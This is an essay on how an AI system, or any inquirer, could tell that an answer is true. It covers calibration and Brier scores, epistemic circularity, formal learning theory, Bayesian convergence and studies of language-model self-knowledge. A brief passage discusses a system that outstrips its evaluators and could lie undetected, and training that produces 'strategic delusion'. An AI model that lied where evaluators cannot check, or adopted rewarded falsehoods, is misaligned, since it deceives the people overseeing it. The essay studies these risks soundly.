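# How an AI system could know that it has found the truth, and what evidence would show it

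## What would it mean for a machine to know that it has found the truth?

People now act on answers from artificial intelligence systems in medicine, law, mathematics and science. Most of these systems are built on large language models, programs that learn from huge collections of text how to continue a passage. Developers then train the models further on human ratings of their replies. An answer can resemble existing text and win raters' approval but still be wrong. Epistemology, statistics and computer science all bear on how anyone could tell that an answer is right, and whether the system itself could tell.

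This question had become practical by December 2022, when the programming site Stack Overflow banned answers written by ChatGPT, a week after OpenAI released it. *Truth Machines* (Munn, Magee and Arora, 2023) reports that the staff banned the answers because they were often wrong but usually looked as if they might be good. Models have become far better at programming since, in part because running a program exposes many of its errors. The essay *LLM's Verification Problem* (2026) finds tremendous progress in code, mathematics and web search, where checking an answer takes less work than producing it. Translation doesn't have this advantage, and neither does extracting one particular number from each of a million untidy documents. To check a number, someone has to find the document, find the table and read it, which means repeating the original work.

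### Four things that come apart

Suppose a disease has appeared in several towns and nobody knows why. There are ten candidate causes, and the actual one is a bacterium in the drinking water. Somebody asks an AI system for the cause, and it names the bacterium.

The answer is true, but it may still be worth very little. If the system picked at random among the ten candidates, it had one chance in ten of being right, and it will have the same chance on the next disease with ten candidates.

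Suppose the system now compares what the patients and their healthy neighbours ate and drank, discards every candidate that cannot explain the pattern of cases, and names what is left. For diseases of this kind, this method finds the actual cause nine times in ten. The system gives the same answer as before, but it is now reliable. Reliability is a property of its method over a whole range of questions, so it does not guarantee any single answer. One diagnosis in ten is wrong, and it may look no different from the other nine.

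A system can be reliable without knowing that it is. If nobody ever told a reliable system how its earlier diagnoses turned out, and nothing in its data bore on why its method works, it would have no grounds for thinking itself reliable. To know that it is reliable, the system would need evidence about its own record or method, its confidence would have to depend on that evidence, and the method would have to be reliable in fact. This sense of "know" requires no view about machine consciousness. Philosophers have long disputed whether any inquirer can get such evidence entirely from within. Even good grounds and a true answer are not quite enough for knowledge. If a clerk mixed up two sets of water samples, and an arithmetic error happened to cancel the mix-up, the system would be right by luck even though it had followed a sound method.

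The last thing is being able to show someone else that the answer is right. The system hands over its comparisons and names the well. An outside laboratory grows the bacterium from the well water, the town closes the well, and new cases stop, so nobody has to trust the system any more. This doesn't depend on the other achievements. The laboratory would have confirmed the random guess just as readily, so an answer can be demonstrably right even if the method behind it is unreliable. A system could also have excellent grounds for trusting its own method that no outsider is able to read.

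That last possibility worries people who expect AI systems to surpass their evaluators. *Truthful AI* (2021), a paper on developing and governing AI that does not lie, considers a system that understands a topic better than its evaluators and makes a claim they cannot verify. They can penalise the claim and lose the benefit of the system's better understanding, or assume it is correct and leave the system free to lie. Another model could check the claim, but *LLM's Verification Problem* calls this circular when checking is about as hard as solving, because it is unclear how much credibility the second model adds to the first.

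### What "true" means

The answer "a bacterium in the water causes this disease" is true if a bacterium in the water causes this disease, and otherwise it is false. *Truthful AI* adopts this minimal view, on which a statement "S" is true if and only if S, because it is compatible with many philosophical theories that are more ambitious. It fits best with the correspondence theory. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Truth* (2006) describes that theory as holding that a matching fact in the world makes a belief true, and that a belief with no matching fact is false.

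Other theories of truth would change what counts as evidence. On a coherence theory, a belief is true when it belongs to a coherent system of beliefs, and its defenders mean this as an account of what truth is, not only a test for it. The diagnosis's fit with everything else believed would then settle whether it is true, whereas on the everyday view the fit only supports it. *The Pragmatic Theory of Truth* (2019), in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, explains that pragmatic theories tie truth to inquiry and use. For Charles Sanders Peirce, the true opinion is the one that would survive endless investigation, so the evidence for an opinion is that it has survived so far. William James looked to whether a belief proves dependable when people act on it. John Dewey held that claims are neither true nor false before anyone tests them, so the system's lucky guess about the bacterium was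 not yet true when the system made it. On the everyday view, the guess was true all along and people found out later. Peirce complained that this view, correspondence, gives no help in discovering truths, and he was right. It separates a fact from the evidence for it, which is why it is hard to know when one has found the truth.

### One answer and the average

*Truthful AI* distinguishes between evaluating a single statement and evaluating a system, which can be judged by how often it states falsehoods and how bad the worst ones are. A town that has to decide about its well needs to evaluate one answer, while a hospital deciding whether to buy the system needs to evaluate its answers overall.

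A system's overall accuracy is a poor guide to whether a particular answer is right, and one confirmed answer is a poor guide to overall accuracy. Say the system has diagnosed 100 diseases and got 90 right. It was right about 86 of the 90 infections but only 4 of the 10 inherited disorders. Someone with an inherited disorder who reads "90% accurate" is relying on a system that gets such cases right four times in ten. An average applies to a new case only to the extent that the case resembles those used to calculate it. In the other direction, the laboratory's culture settles the question of the well but gives the hospital almost no evidence about whether the system will diagnose the next disease correctly.

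A clerk who checks 400 randomly chosen numbers from the million documents and finds 360 correct can estimate the system's accuracy at about 90%, give or take three percentage points. About 100,000 of the numbers are then probably wrong, but the clerk can't tell which ones from the average alone.

### Truthful, honest, truth-seeking

*Truthful AI* gives definitions exact enough to reason with. For every statement S:

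- a truthful system states S only if S is true;
- an honest system states S only if it believes S;
- an undeluded system believes S only if S is true.

An honest and undeluded system is therefore truthful. Honesty alone is not enough, since a system that firmly believes in an airborne toxin, and names the toxin, is honest but wrong. One true statement doesn't prove honesty either, since a system that believes in the toxin and wants to mislead the town might name the bacterium and be right by accident. Such accidents become unlikely over many statements, and according to the paper, a fully truthful system is almost certain to be honest. A system that has no beliefs and makes no statements passes all three tests, and silence alone is enough to pass the tests for truthfulness and honesty, so anyone who measures truthfulness must also count the questions a system leaves unanswered.

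The paper argues that standards for AI should prioritise truthfulness over honesty. It is unclear what a model believes, or whether "belief" is the right word for anything inside some models. If training rewards a false statement while punishing dishonesty, the system can satisfy both by coming to believe the falsehood, which the paper calls strategic delusion. A weakness of the proposal is that examiners often do not know what is false. The paper concedes this and adopts a more modest standard, the avoidance of "negligent falsehoods", which are statements that an AI system should have been able to recognise as unacceptably likely to be false. Honesty is still useful as evidence because an honest system's answer is a good guide to what the system believes. How well that answer indicates the truth depends on how well the system forms beliefs.

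Truth-seeking means forming and revising beliefs in response to evidence. If the system receives reports of new cases in a town with a different water supply, its confidence in the bacterium should fall, even though the bacterium is the cause, and stay lower until someone learns that the new patients had all visited the first town. Truth-seeking can therefore lead away from the truth for a while. A system could also seek the truth diligently and misreport what it found. Truth-seeking is hard to measure, especially on questions where nobody knows the right answers.

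Official documents use these words loosely. *Increasing Public Trust in Artificial Intelligence Through Unbiased AI Principles* (Vought, 2025), a memorandum from the White House budget director to federal agencies, lists "truth-seeking" as a principle for the language models they buy. It explains this as being truthful when asked for facts or analysis. The models must also "acknowledge uncertainty where reliable information is incomplete or contradictory" (Government Executive, 2025). Apart from a clause on prioritising scientific inquiry, these requirements concern the model's output, and a model could meet them without revising anything in response to evidence. Anthropic's constitution, published in January 2026 to describe how its Claude models should behave, calls a model truthful if it sincerely asserts only what it believes, which is honesty by the definitions above. The same document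 treats honesty as partly a practice of "continually tracking the truth", which is closer to truth-seeking.

### Ground truth and the records of it

Ground truth is the fact that makes an answer right or wrong, or a record of that fact obtained independently of the system being tested. In the example, it is the bacterium in the well, or the laboratory's culture of it. An answer key is the set of recorded answers that testers use to grade a system. A label is one entry in the answer key, or one trusted verdict that an answer is right or wrong.

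It matters that a check on a model's answers is independent of the data the model learned from. Munn and colleagues imagine a model trained only on European texts written before 1500, which would still place the Earth at the centre of the universe. Its answer would match an answer key compiled from those same texts. They conclude that a language model can produce truths but cannot verify them, because it has no access to anything outside its data. This was a sound point about models that only continue text. *LLM's Verification Problem* describes how, by 2026, systems were running the code they wrote, submitting proofs to proof-checking software such as Lean, and trying again until the result passed. On questions where such a check exists, the system does receive feedback from outside its own text.

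Munn and colleagues press a second objection, that ground truth in AI is always subjective, because people decide how to frame a problem and what counts as a good solution. For InstructGPT, a forerunner of ChatGPT, OpenAI had 40 workers rank the model's replies, and the workers disagreed a good deal. That is a strong argument about answer keys and a weak one about facts. Whoever fills in the key, the bacterium is in the well or it is not. What follows is that keys contain mistakes and that the mistakes distort grades. If 5 labels in 100 are wrong, a perfect system scores 95, and a system that has picked up the compilers' errors along with their knowledge scores 100. (Some writers use the term differently again. In *Truthful AI* the "ground truth process" is the procedure by which evaluators decide whether a statement is too likely to be false.)

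A held-out test uses questions that the system has not been tuned on and whose answers it has not seen. If its training text included a report on the contaminated well, the system could name the bacterium by repeating that report, so a correct answer would not show how well it would do on a disease that nobody has explained.

### Confidence and how to score it

Many systems can attach a probability to an answer. A system is well calibrated if these probabilities match how often its answers are right, so nine in ten of the answers it gives at 90% confidence should be correct. Because a single answer cannot be well or badly calibrated, measuring calibration requires many answers and labels showing which are correct.

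The Brier score, which Glenn Brier proposed in 1950 for checking weather forecasts, measures overall performance as the average squared difference between the probability stated for each answer and the outcome (1 if the answer was right, 0 if it was wrong). Lower is better. If a system gives 100 answers at 90% confidence and 90 are right, each right answer contributes (0.9 − 1)² = 0.01 and each wrong one (0.9 − 0)² = 0.81. The total is 0.9 + 8.1 = 9, so the score is 0.09. A system that always gives 50% scores 0.25 however many answers are right, because (0.5 − 1)² and (0.5 − 0)² are both 0.25.

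On average, the rule penalizes a system for overstating or understating its chance of being right. If that chance is p and the system states q, its expected score is (q − p)² + p(1 − p), which is lowest, and therefore best, when q equals p.

Well-calibrated forecasts can still give almost no information. Suppose two forecasters estimate how likely each of 200 outbreaks is to be bacterial, and 60 of them are. The first answers 30% every time. This forecaster is perfectly calibrated, because 30% of the outbreaks are bacterial, but cannot tell one outbreak from another. The resulting Brier score is 0.3 × 0.7 = 0.21. The second gives 90% for 50 outbreaks, of which 45 are bacterial, and 10% for the other 150, of which 15 are. This forecaster is also perfectly calibrated, but has a better score of 0.09.

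A standard decomposition shows where the difference comes from:

Brier score = calibration error − resolution + uncertainty

Both forecasters have a calibration error of zero and an uncertainty of 0.21, which depends only on the base rate. Resolution measures how far the outcomes in each confidence group depart from the overall rate. It is zero for the constant forecaster, whose forecasts form only one group. For the other forecaster, it is 0.25 × (0.9 − 0.3)² + 0.75 × (0.1 − 0.3)² = 0.12. Subtracting this from the uncertainty of 0.21 leaves 0.09.

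The earlier example of 100 answers at 90% has the same problem. That system is calibrated, so in one sense its confidence accurately reflects its reliability. But it gives the ten wrong answers the same 90% as the others, so a town can't use the number to tell whether its own diagnosis is among the ten.

People have proposed many other signs that an AI system is right: something in its internal states, a careful reader's verdict, agreement among several systems, a proof, winning an argument before a judge, a high score on a held-out test, a forecast that comes true, or an experiment that works. For each sign, we can ask which of the four things it is evidence for: that this answer is true, that the system is reliable, that the system knows it is reliable, or that it can show its reliability to someone who does not already trust it.

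## Can any inquirer tell when it has reached the truth?

A sign that an answer is true helps only someone who has a reason to trust the sign. The obvious way to get a reason is to test the sign on answers already known to be right or wrong, but somebody had to sort those answers by some method, and that method needs a reason for trust as well. Philosophers call this the problem of the criterion. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Roderick M. Chisholm* sets out the two questions the American philosopher used to state it: What do we know, and how are we to decide, in a particular case, whether we know? To list what we know, we need a way of deciding cases, but to find a good way, we need some cases of knowledge to test it on.

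Chisholm saw three possible solutions. Particularists start from cases they take themselves to know, such as that they have hands, and judge methods by whether they get these cases right. Methodists start from a method, such as trusting the senses, and accept its results. Sceptics hold that we can start from neither. A particularist has no argument to offer people who start from different cases, a methodist has no grounds for choosing one method over another, and a sceptic can't claim to know that the well is to blame rather than a curse. Chisholm was a particularist, but in *The Problem of the Criterion* (1982) he stressed "how unappealing, in the end, each of the possible solutions is". Pickavance (2011), in *Skeptics Can Win (But Almost Never Will)*, argues that there are only two solutions, scepticism and a view close to particularism. People who test AI systems are mostly particularists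 in practice, since they take the labels in an answer key as known and judge the system by them.

### Checking a source against itself

William Alston, another American philosopher, argued in the 1980s that the most basic human sources of belief are in the same position. The natural argument that the senses are reliable appeals to their track record, and *Why Worry about Epistemic Circularity?* sets it out: on many past occasions my senses indicated something about my surroundings and it was true, so my senses are probably accurate in general.

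The second step causes the trouble. Anyone who wants to confirm that there really was a cup on the table has to look, or touch it, or ask someone who looked. The argument doesn't assume its conclusion as a premise, so it isn't circular in the ordinary way, but nobody could be in a position to use it without already relying on the senses. Alston called this epistemic circularity. According to the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Epistemic Circularity*, he found it in every attempt to show that perception, memory, introspection or reasoning is reliable. (Mathematics has a precise relative of the problem in Gödel's theorem that a consistent formal system of arithmetic cannot prove its own consistency.)

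Alston thought such arguments can justify their conclusions if the senses are reliable, meaning that they yield mostly true beliefs in the situations people normally encounter, leaving aside worlds in which a demon deceives everyone. Beliefs about cups are then justified without any earlier proof that the senses work, and an argument can build on them. But a fortune-teller can construct the same kind of argument by consulting a crystal ball about how often it has been right. Her argument fails because the ball is unreliable, but she can't find that out by consulting it. *Why Worry about Epistemic Circularity?* concludes that accepting circular arguments has more serious drawbacks than Alston thought.

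The philosopher Jonathan Vogel gave the problem its best-known form in 2000. A woman called Roxanne relies on her car's petrol gauge but has never checked whether it works. One day it reads "full", so she believes that the tank is full. She can also see that the gauge reads "full", so she concludes that it is right this time. The next day it reads "¼" and she reasons the same way. After ten days she has counted ten correct readings out of ten, and she infers that the gauge is reliable.

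Suppose Roxanne doesn't know whether her petrol gauge is a good one, right 95% of the time, or a poor one, right 60% of the time. She checks it once a day for ten days against a dipstick that is always right. If the days are independent, a good gauge has about a 60% chance (0.95¹⁰) of matching the dipstick every time, and a poor gauge has about a 0.6% chance (0.6¹⁰). Ten matches are therefore about 99 times as likely with a good gauge as with a poor one. But if she checks the gauge against itself, either gauge is certain to match every time, so the results can't help her tell which one she has, however many days she continues.

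The dipstick could have disagreed with the gauge, so this kind of evidence can expose a bad gauge. But Roxanne has to read the dipstick with her eyes, so Alston's circle remains, and the evidence cannot prove that anything is reliable without trusting something beforehand.

### Knowing without knowing that one knows

Reliabilism is the most influential attempt to break the circle. *Reliabilism, Bootstrapping, and Epistemic Circularity* gives a basic version, on which a belief is justified if a highly reliable process produced it and the believer has no evidence that undermines it. The believer doesn't need to have shown that the process is reliable, so neither of Chisholm's questions has to come first. If Roxanne's gauge works, she can know that her tank is full just by reading the gauge, as a child can know that it is raining without a theory of vision.

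Vogel meant the gauge as an objection to this view. Titelbaum restates the case in *Tell Me You Love Me* and specifies that the gauge really is reliable, which makes the objection stronger. Roxanne's beliefs about her petrol and about where the needle points are then both justified, and together they entail that the reading is correct. If she can generalise from ten such cases, she has come to know that her gauge is reliable without ever testing it. Philosophers call this bootstrapping.

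Reliabilists disagree about how to answer. Titelbaum objects to any "no-lose" investigation, one that can support a claim but cannot undermine it. He argues that to rule these out without becoming a sceptic, one must give up either the attractive idea that people can extend their justified beliefs by deduction or the equally attractive idea that a belief's justification may depend on facts outside the believer's awareness, as reliabilism claims. But Douven and Kelp (2013), in *Proper bootstrapping*, think that fairly modest restrictions on reasoning like Roxanne's are enough to save reliabilism. Kallestrup (2012), in *Bootstrap and rollback*, criticises attempts to accept the conclusion and grant her easy knowledge.

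A restriction seems better, because the arithmetic above already gives a reason for one. Roxanne's ten readings should not raise her confidence in the gauge when a bad gauge would have given the same readings. She still knows that the tank is full, but she doesn't know that her gauge is reliable, so she may have no way of telling that her belief about the tank is knowledge.

That result contradicts the old and appealing principle, often called KK, that anyone who knows something also knows that they know it. If KK were true, an inquirer who had reached knowledge would always be able to tell. In *Knowledge and Its Limits* (2000), the British philosopher Timothy Williamson argued, without assuming reliabilism, that KK is false. His argument concerns a man looking at a distant tree that is 600 inches (about 15 metres) tall. The man can judge its height roughly but not to the inch. Four premises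 then lead to a contradiction.

1. *Starting point.* The man knows that the tree is not 0 inches tall.
2. *Margin for error.* He knows that his eyes are not accurate to the inch. So, for every whole number i, he knows that if the tree is i + 1 inches tall, he does not know that it isn't i inches tall.
3. *Deduction.* He knows whatever he deduces from things he knows.
4. *KK.* If he knows something, he knows that he knows it.

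He knows that the tree isn't 0 inches tall, so by KK he knows that he knows this. By the margin for error, he also knows that if the tree were 1 inch tall, he would not know that it isn't 0. He deduces that the tree isn't 1 inch tall, and by the deduction premise he knows it. If he repeats this reasoning for each inch, after 600 rounds he knows that the tree isn't 600 inches tall. But the tree is 600 inches tall, and nobody can know a falsehood, so at least one premise must be false. The starting point is hard to dispute, and the margin for error describes ordinary eyesight. Williamson keeps the deduction premise too and rejects KK.

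Defenders of KK can reject the deduction premise. Each deduction from slightly uncertain beliefs may add a little risk, and 600 small risks add up to a large one. That is a fair point about long chains of reasoning, but it means admitting that careful deduction from what one knows may not yield knowledge. Defenders can also deny that the man knows his margin for error at every height, though it would be odd if knowing more about the limits of his eyesight caused the problem.

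A simple model of the same idea shows how the man can know something without knowing that he knows it. Suppose the tree is 600 inches tall, and he knows a claim about it exactly when the claim would still be true at any height within 50 inches of the real one. He knows that the tree is over 530 inches, because that is true at every height from 550 to 650. To know that he knows it, he would have to know it at all of those heights too, and at 550 he wouldn't, because 500 would then be within his margin. He does know that he knows that the tree is over 480 inches. Knowing that one knows is therefore possible in this model, but it takes a wider margin than knowing does, and claims at the edge of what an inquirer can discern don't have that wider margin.

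### Arriving without a signal

In the 1960s, the philosopher Hilary Putnam and the computer scientist E. Mark Gold began to study whether a method is bound to end up with the right answer, however the evidence turns out, rather than whether an inquirer can certify an answer when giving it. Gold studied language learning, in which a learner hears one sentence after another and guesses a grammar each time. The encyclopedia article *Language identification in the limit* explains that the learner succeeds if it makes only finitely many wrong guesses and then keeps the right one for good, even if it can't announce that it has succeeded. Clark Glymour, Kevin Kelly and other philosophers developed this approach into formal learning theory, a general theory of which questions inquiry can settle.

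An inquirer watching an endless stream of 0s and 1s arrive one digit at a time might want to know whether the hypothesis "no 1 will ever appear" is true. Three definitions, adapted from the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Formal Learning Theory* (2002), describe what an inquirer could hope for.

- A hypothesis is *verifiable with certainty* if, whenever it is true, some finite run of observations eventually rules out every alternative.
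- It is *refutable with certainty* if, whenever it is false, some finite run of observations eventually rules it out.
- It is *decidable in the limit* if some method, on every possible stream, eventually settles on the right answer and never leaves it. The method need not give any signal that it has settled.

All three are relative to background assumptions about which streams are possible.

"No 1 will ever appear" is refutable, because a single 1 refutes it, but it isn't verifiable, because a 1 could follow any finite run of 0s. It is still decidable in the limit, because a method that answers "yes" from the start and switches to "no" as soon as a 1 appears will end up right on every possible stream after changing its answer at most once. If the stream is all 0s, the method is right from the first digit and never changes its answer. If the first 1 is the millionth digit, the method is wrong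 999,999 times, then switches to "no" and is right forever after.

In the all-zero world, however, the moment of certainty never comes. Suppose someone adds a rule to the method: after n zeros, declare the matter closed. Whatever n is, there is a possible stream with exactly n zeros followed by a 1, and on that stream the declaration is false. So the inquirer has the truth from the beginning and keeps it, yet at no point does the evidence distinguish this world from one in which the next digit is a 1. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy makes the point about a birdwatcher who wonders whether all ravens are black, and borrows a phrase from William James: "no bell tolls" when science has found the right answer. (A bell does toll if a 1 appears, but only for the answer "no".)

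A more cautious method would say nothing until a 1 appears. It never makes a mistake, but if every digit is 0, it never answers the question. Learning theorists count this as a failure. They agree with the sceptic that the next digit could be a 1, however many 0s have come before, and object only that someone who refuses to go beyond the evidence can't reach the truth when every digit is 0.

Other hypotheses about the same stream behave quite differently:

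| Hypothesis | Verifiable with certainty? | Refutable with certainty? | Decidable in the limit? |
|---|---|---|---|
| The third digit is a 1 | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| A 1 will appear at some point | Yes | No | Yes |
| No 1 will ever appear | No | Yes | Yes |
| Only finitely many 1s will appear | No | No | No |
| The same, if the stream is sure to end in all 0s or all 1s | No | No | Yes |

No method can settle whether only finitely many 1s will appear, because an adversary can defeat any method. The adversary sends 0s until the method outputs "finitely many", which it must eventually do, or it would be wrong if the 0s went on forever. The adversary then sends 1s until the method outputs "infinitely many", which it must also eventually do, and repeats the cycle forever. The resulting stream contains infinitely many 1s, but the method never settles on an answer. The background assumption in the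 last row of the table rules out this stream, and a simple method then works. It outputs "finitely many" whenever the latest digit is a 0 and "infinitely many" whenever it is a 1. So whether an inquirer can reach the truth can depend on what it is entitled to assume beforehand, and the stream may never confirm that assumption.

Sometimes no amount of the available kind of evidence can show which theory is true. Glymour argued that some layouts of the mind's parts would produce the same behaviour in every normal and brain-damaged patient, so no study of behaviour could distinguish those layouts. Jeffrey Bub replied that researchers could infer the layout from behaviour if they made restrictive assumptions about how the parts connect.

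A guarantee of being right eventually is weak, because a method could answer "a 1 is coming" for the first trillion zeros, then switch to the sensible rule, and still count as convergent. The philosopher Wesley Salmon made this objection to long-run convergence in general, and learning theorists answer it by adding a second goal, to change one's mind as few times as possible. Someone who predicts a 1 after seeing only 0s must eventually give up that prediction or be wrong in the all-zero world. If a 1 then turns up, they must change their mind again, when one change would have been enough. The Stanford entry generalises this into a defence of simple theories. Under suitable definitions, an inquirer who always prefers the simplest hypothesis that fits the data needs the fewest changes of mind, even if the world is not simple. This gives some guidance for the short run, but no date by which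 the last change will have happened.

Chance makes the truth even harder to recognise. A million tails in a row would make the hypothesis that a coin lands heads 90% of the time extremely improbable, but would not logically refute it. For statistical questions, learning theorists therefore require only that a method's chance of giving the right answer approach 100% as the sample grows. That chance can fall along the way. A test that has a 90% chance of recognising an effective vaccine with 1,000 patients could have only an 80% chance with 1,500, and according to the entry, common statistical methods are liable to such reversals.

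### What a Bayesian can be certain of

Bayesian inquirers give every hypothesis a starting probability, called a prior, rather than a yes or no, and revise it by the rules of probability as evidence comes in. They seem to have a much stronger guarantee. *Deceptive Credences* (2020) states a theorem that the mathematician Joseph Doob proved in the mid-twentieth century. If the complete stream of data would settle a hypothesis, then as the data arrive, the inquirer's probability for that hypothesis converges to 1 if it is true and to 0 if it is false, except on a set of streams that has probability zero.

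For example, suppose an inquirer gives a 50% chance to a machine that prints only 0s and a 50% chance to one that tosses a fair coin for each digit. After ten 0s, the probability that no 1 will ever appear is 0.5 / (0.5 + 0.5 × 0.5¹⁰), or about 99.9%. That probability rises with every further 0 but never reaches 100%, so this inquirer can't be certain that it has reached the truth either.

The exception in the theorem matters because the probabilities in it are the inquirer's own. A second inquirer, certain from the start that the digits are coin tosses, gives the all-zero stream probability zero. After a million 0s, it still gives probability zero to the hypothesis that no 1 will ever appear. If the stream really is all zeros, the inquirer is permanently mistaken, but this is consistent with Doob's theorem because the inquirer had given that stream probability zero.

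David Blackwell and Lester Dubins proved a related result in 1962. If two inquirers agree about which events have probability zero, both are certain that enough shared evidence will bring their forecasts of all future events arbitrarily close together. This explains how people with very different opinions can come to agree, but they may agree on a falsehood. For example, two inquirers who both rule out the all-zero stream will keep denying that it has occurred even when it has.

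Belot (2013), in *Bayesian Orgulity* ("orgulity" is an old word for pride), uses Doob's theorem to criticize Bayesianism. He considers questions like the one about finitely many 1s, for which every finite run of data is compatible with both answers. A Bayesian is open-minded about such a question if, whatever the data so far, some continuation would push the probability of "finitely many" to at least one half and another would push it below. An adversary can use the bait and switch described above to keep an open-minded Bayesian switching between answers forever. Belot proves that data streams with this effect are typical in a standard topological sense, which means that the streams on which the Bayesian succeeds are negligible. Yet by Doob's theorem the Bayesian must be certain of success. Belot concludes that the Bayesian account "renders a certain sort of arrogance rationally mandatory".

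The replies mostly criticize Belot's use of "typical". Simon Huttegger argues that topology is a theory of closeness and limits while probability is a theory of rational belief, so there is no reason why a topologically large set should be probable. An example in Zaffora Blando's *Pride and Probability* supports him. Someone tossing a fair coin forever should be certain that the share of heads will approach one half, but the sequences in which it does are topologically negligible. *Standards for Modest Bayesian Credences* adds that Belot's topological standard would itself demand extreme prior opinions about long-run frequencies. The paper instead calls inquirers modest when new facts can resolve their disputes, and it uses Blackwell and Dubins's result to specify when that happens.

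Other philosophers agree that an inquirer shouldn't be certain of success, and they change the rules of probability to avoid this certainty. Under the usual rule of countable additivity, the probability that one of an endless list of mutually exclusive possibilities is true equals the sum of their individual probabilities. Adam Elga's *Bayesian Humility* shows that Bayesians who drop this rule are free to doubt that they will converge to the truth. Michael Nielsen and Rush Stewart's *Obligation, Permission, and Bayesian Orgulity* defends a similar reply. *Deceptive Credences* objects that the probabilities proposed in these papers are deceptive rather than modest.

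Huttegger and his allies have the stronger argument about typicality, but a narrower point of Belot's survives it. Bayesians rate their chances of success just as highly on hopeless-looking questions as on easy ones, provided that the complete data would settle the answer. Their certainty that they will find the truth therefore gives an outsider no evidence that they will. Belot's survey of earlier mathematical results illustrates this. If a process has finitely many possible outcomes, like a die, a Bayesian whose prior rules out no region of possibilities is all but guaranteed to learn the true odds. With infinitely many possible outcomes, a prior that leaves the truth open can still lead the inquirer, on ordinary data, to ever greater confidence in one particular falsehood. Other priors for the same problem always succeed, so the choice of prior can determine whether the inquirer finds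 the truth, and the rules of probability alone don't settle which prior to use. Beddor (2026), in *The Reliabilist and the Bayesian*, proposes using reliabilism to choose.

Zaffora Blando distinguishes more kinds of question. When an inquirer is measuring a continuous quantity such as temperature, and each new digit narrows the range, any prior that rules out no finite run of data leads to the truth on every possible data stream. The same holds for questions that a fixed number of observations will settle, such as whether the first 50 patients all recovered. But once questions become complex enough, some of them have the problem Belot described.

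The outbreak in the earlier example raises questions of all these kinds. "This well contains the bacterium" is verifiable, because the system can learn that it is true from a sound laboratory culture. "Every case of this disease comes from contaminated water" is refutable, because one patient infected some other way would disprove it. A system that believes this claim may be right, but its evidence will never rule out a future exception. "The disease will eventually die out" means that only finitely many cases will ever occur. If the future has no end and nothing more is known about how the disease spreads, no method is guaranteed even to settle on the right answer.

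## Can a model tell from its own confidence or internal states?

Suppose a model answers 1,000 questions and states 90% confidence in each answer. In one possible world 900 of the answers are right, and in another none are. The worlds differ only in the facts the questions are about, so the model produces the same transcript in both. Anyone estimating the gap between the model's confidence and its accuracy from the transcript alone must therefore give the same estimate in both worlds. The true gap is 0 in the first world and 0.9 in the second, so any estimate is off by at least 0.45 in one of them.

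*The Verification Tax* (Wang, 2026), a preprint by a single independent researcher, gives a general version of this argument that covers every signal computable without labels. Asking a million questions instead of 1,000 doesn't help, and neither does having the model, or another model, reread the answers. Inspecting the model's internal states doesn't help by itself, because those are also the same in both worlds. A model that grades its answers against its own answers gets full marks in both worlds. (The preprint puts the minimum error at 0.5 rather than 0.45, but that requires a gap of 1 on every answer, which is possible only if the model states 100% and is always wrong, or states 0% and is always right.)

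The bound describes a worst case, though, and the second world is strange. A model that has learned from this world's text is unlikely to get everything wrong, and anyone with good reason to assume this can infer something about the model's accuracy from its confidence. But the argument shows that the transcript can't justify that assumption. In practice, people justify it by checking this model, or similar models, against labels on other questions.

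Such checks show that confidence often carries information. Wang tested three models on MMLU, a set of 14,042 multiple-choice questions in 57 subjects, and took each model's confidence from the probability it gave its answer. The rank correlation between confidence and accuracy ranged from 0.55 to 0.95, where 1 means that higher confidence always went with higher accuracy. Confidence correlated less strongly with how miscalibrated a model was, at 0.39 to 0.53. These correlations are well above zero, although Wang calls them near zero. Two of the three were not statistically significant, but they compare too few confidence groups to rule out a real relationship.

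Auditors can detect miscalibration by checking a model's answers against labels, but they need more labels as models improve. Suppose a model claims to be right 99.9% of the time and is really right 99% of the time. An auditor who checks 50 answers will find no errors with probability 95% if the claim is true and 61% if it is false, so finding no errors is only weak evidence for the claim. With 500 answers, the probabilities are 61% and under 1%. Wang proves that nobody can detect miscalibration as large as the error rate itself until the number of labels is roughly one divided by that rate. Measuring the miscalibration precisely takes even more labels. Wang estimates that an auditor using all 14,042 MMLU questions can measure a model's accuracy to within about 0.006, but its calibration error only to within about 0.03. An auditor who chooses which confidence levels to check needs fewer labels,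 but still needs some.

### Learning a confidence signal from labels

A language model gets some of its calibration from its basic training, which has it give each possible next word in a text a probability and then compares those probabilities with the word that came next. That word serves as a label, but it records what somebody wrote, which may not be true. Good calibration over words didn't at first produce good calibration over answers. In *How Can We Know When Language Models Know?*, Jiang, Araki and colleagues (2020) asked whether the probabilities from three models of the time, T5, BART and GPT-2, matched their accuracy on questions, and answered with "a relatively emphatic no".

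*Language Models (Mostly) Know What They Know* (Kadavath, Conerly and colleagues, 2022), a study from Anthropic, gave models multiple-choice questions with lettered options and measured the probability they assigned to each letter. Larger models were better calibrated, and the largest, with 52 billion parameters (the numbers that training adjusts), was well calibrated on a wide range of subjects. When the researchers replaced one option with "none of the above", both accuracy and calibration fell sharply, which suggests that the model was better at comparing options than at judging whether any of them was true.

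The researchers measured a model's confidence in a free-form answer by asking it whether the answer it had proposed was true or false, and taking the probability it gave to "true". Answers that scored above 50% were far more likely to be right than the model's answers in general. But without examples in the prompt, the scores bunched around 50% and were poorly calibrated. Adding 20 solved examples, which are also labeled data, made the scores reasonably calibrated. The models also found their own answers harder to judge than those of smaller models, perhaps because a model's own mistakes tend to look plausible to it.

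Kadavath and colleagues then trained a model to predict, before answering, whether it would get a question right. They collected 30 of the model's answers to each trivia question and graded them against the answer key. If 20 were right, the training data contained that question 20 times with the label "I know" and 10 times with the label "I don't know". They added an output to the model and trained it to predict these labels.

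The table shows how well its predictions carried over to other tasks. AUROC is the probability that a question the model usually gets right receives a higher score than one it usually gets wrong, so 0.5 is no better than chance and 1 is perfect. The table also gives the Brier score, for which lower is better.

| Task | Trained on trivia only (AUROC / Brier) | Trained on the first four tasks (AUROC / Brier) |
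|---|---|---|
| Trivia | 0.864 / 0.151 | 0.873 / 0.145 |
| Arithmetic | 0.928 / 0.194 | 0.987 / 0.042 |
| Completing a passage | 0.606 / 0.431 | 0.853 / 0.108 |
| Writing Python functions | 0.687 / 0.164 | 0.881 / 0.109 |
| School maths problems | 0.624 / 0.200 | 0.752 / 0.121 |

When trained only on trivia, the signal ranked arithmetic questions very well, but its probabilities were far off. On passages, its Brier score was 0.431, much worse than the 0.25 that a constant prediction of 50% would get. It gave nearly every passage a low probability, including those the model could complete. Training on labels from the new tasks corrected most of these problems.

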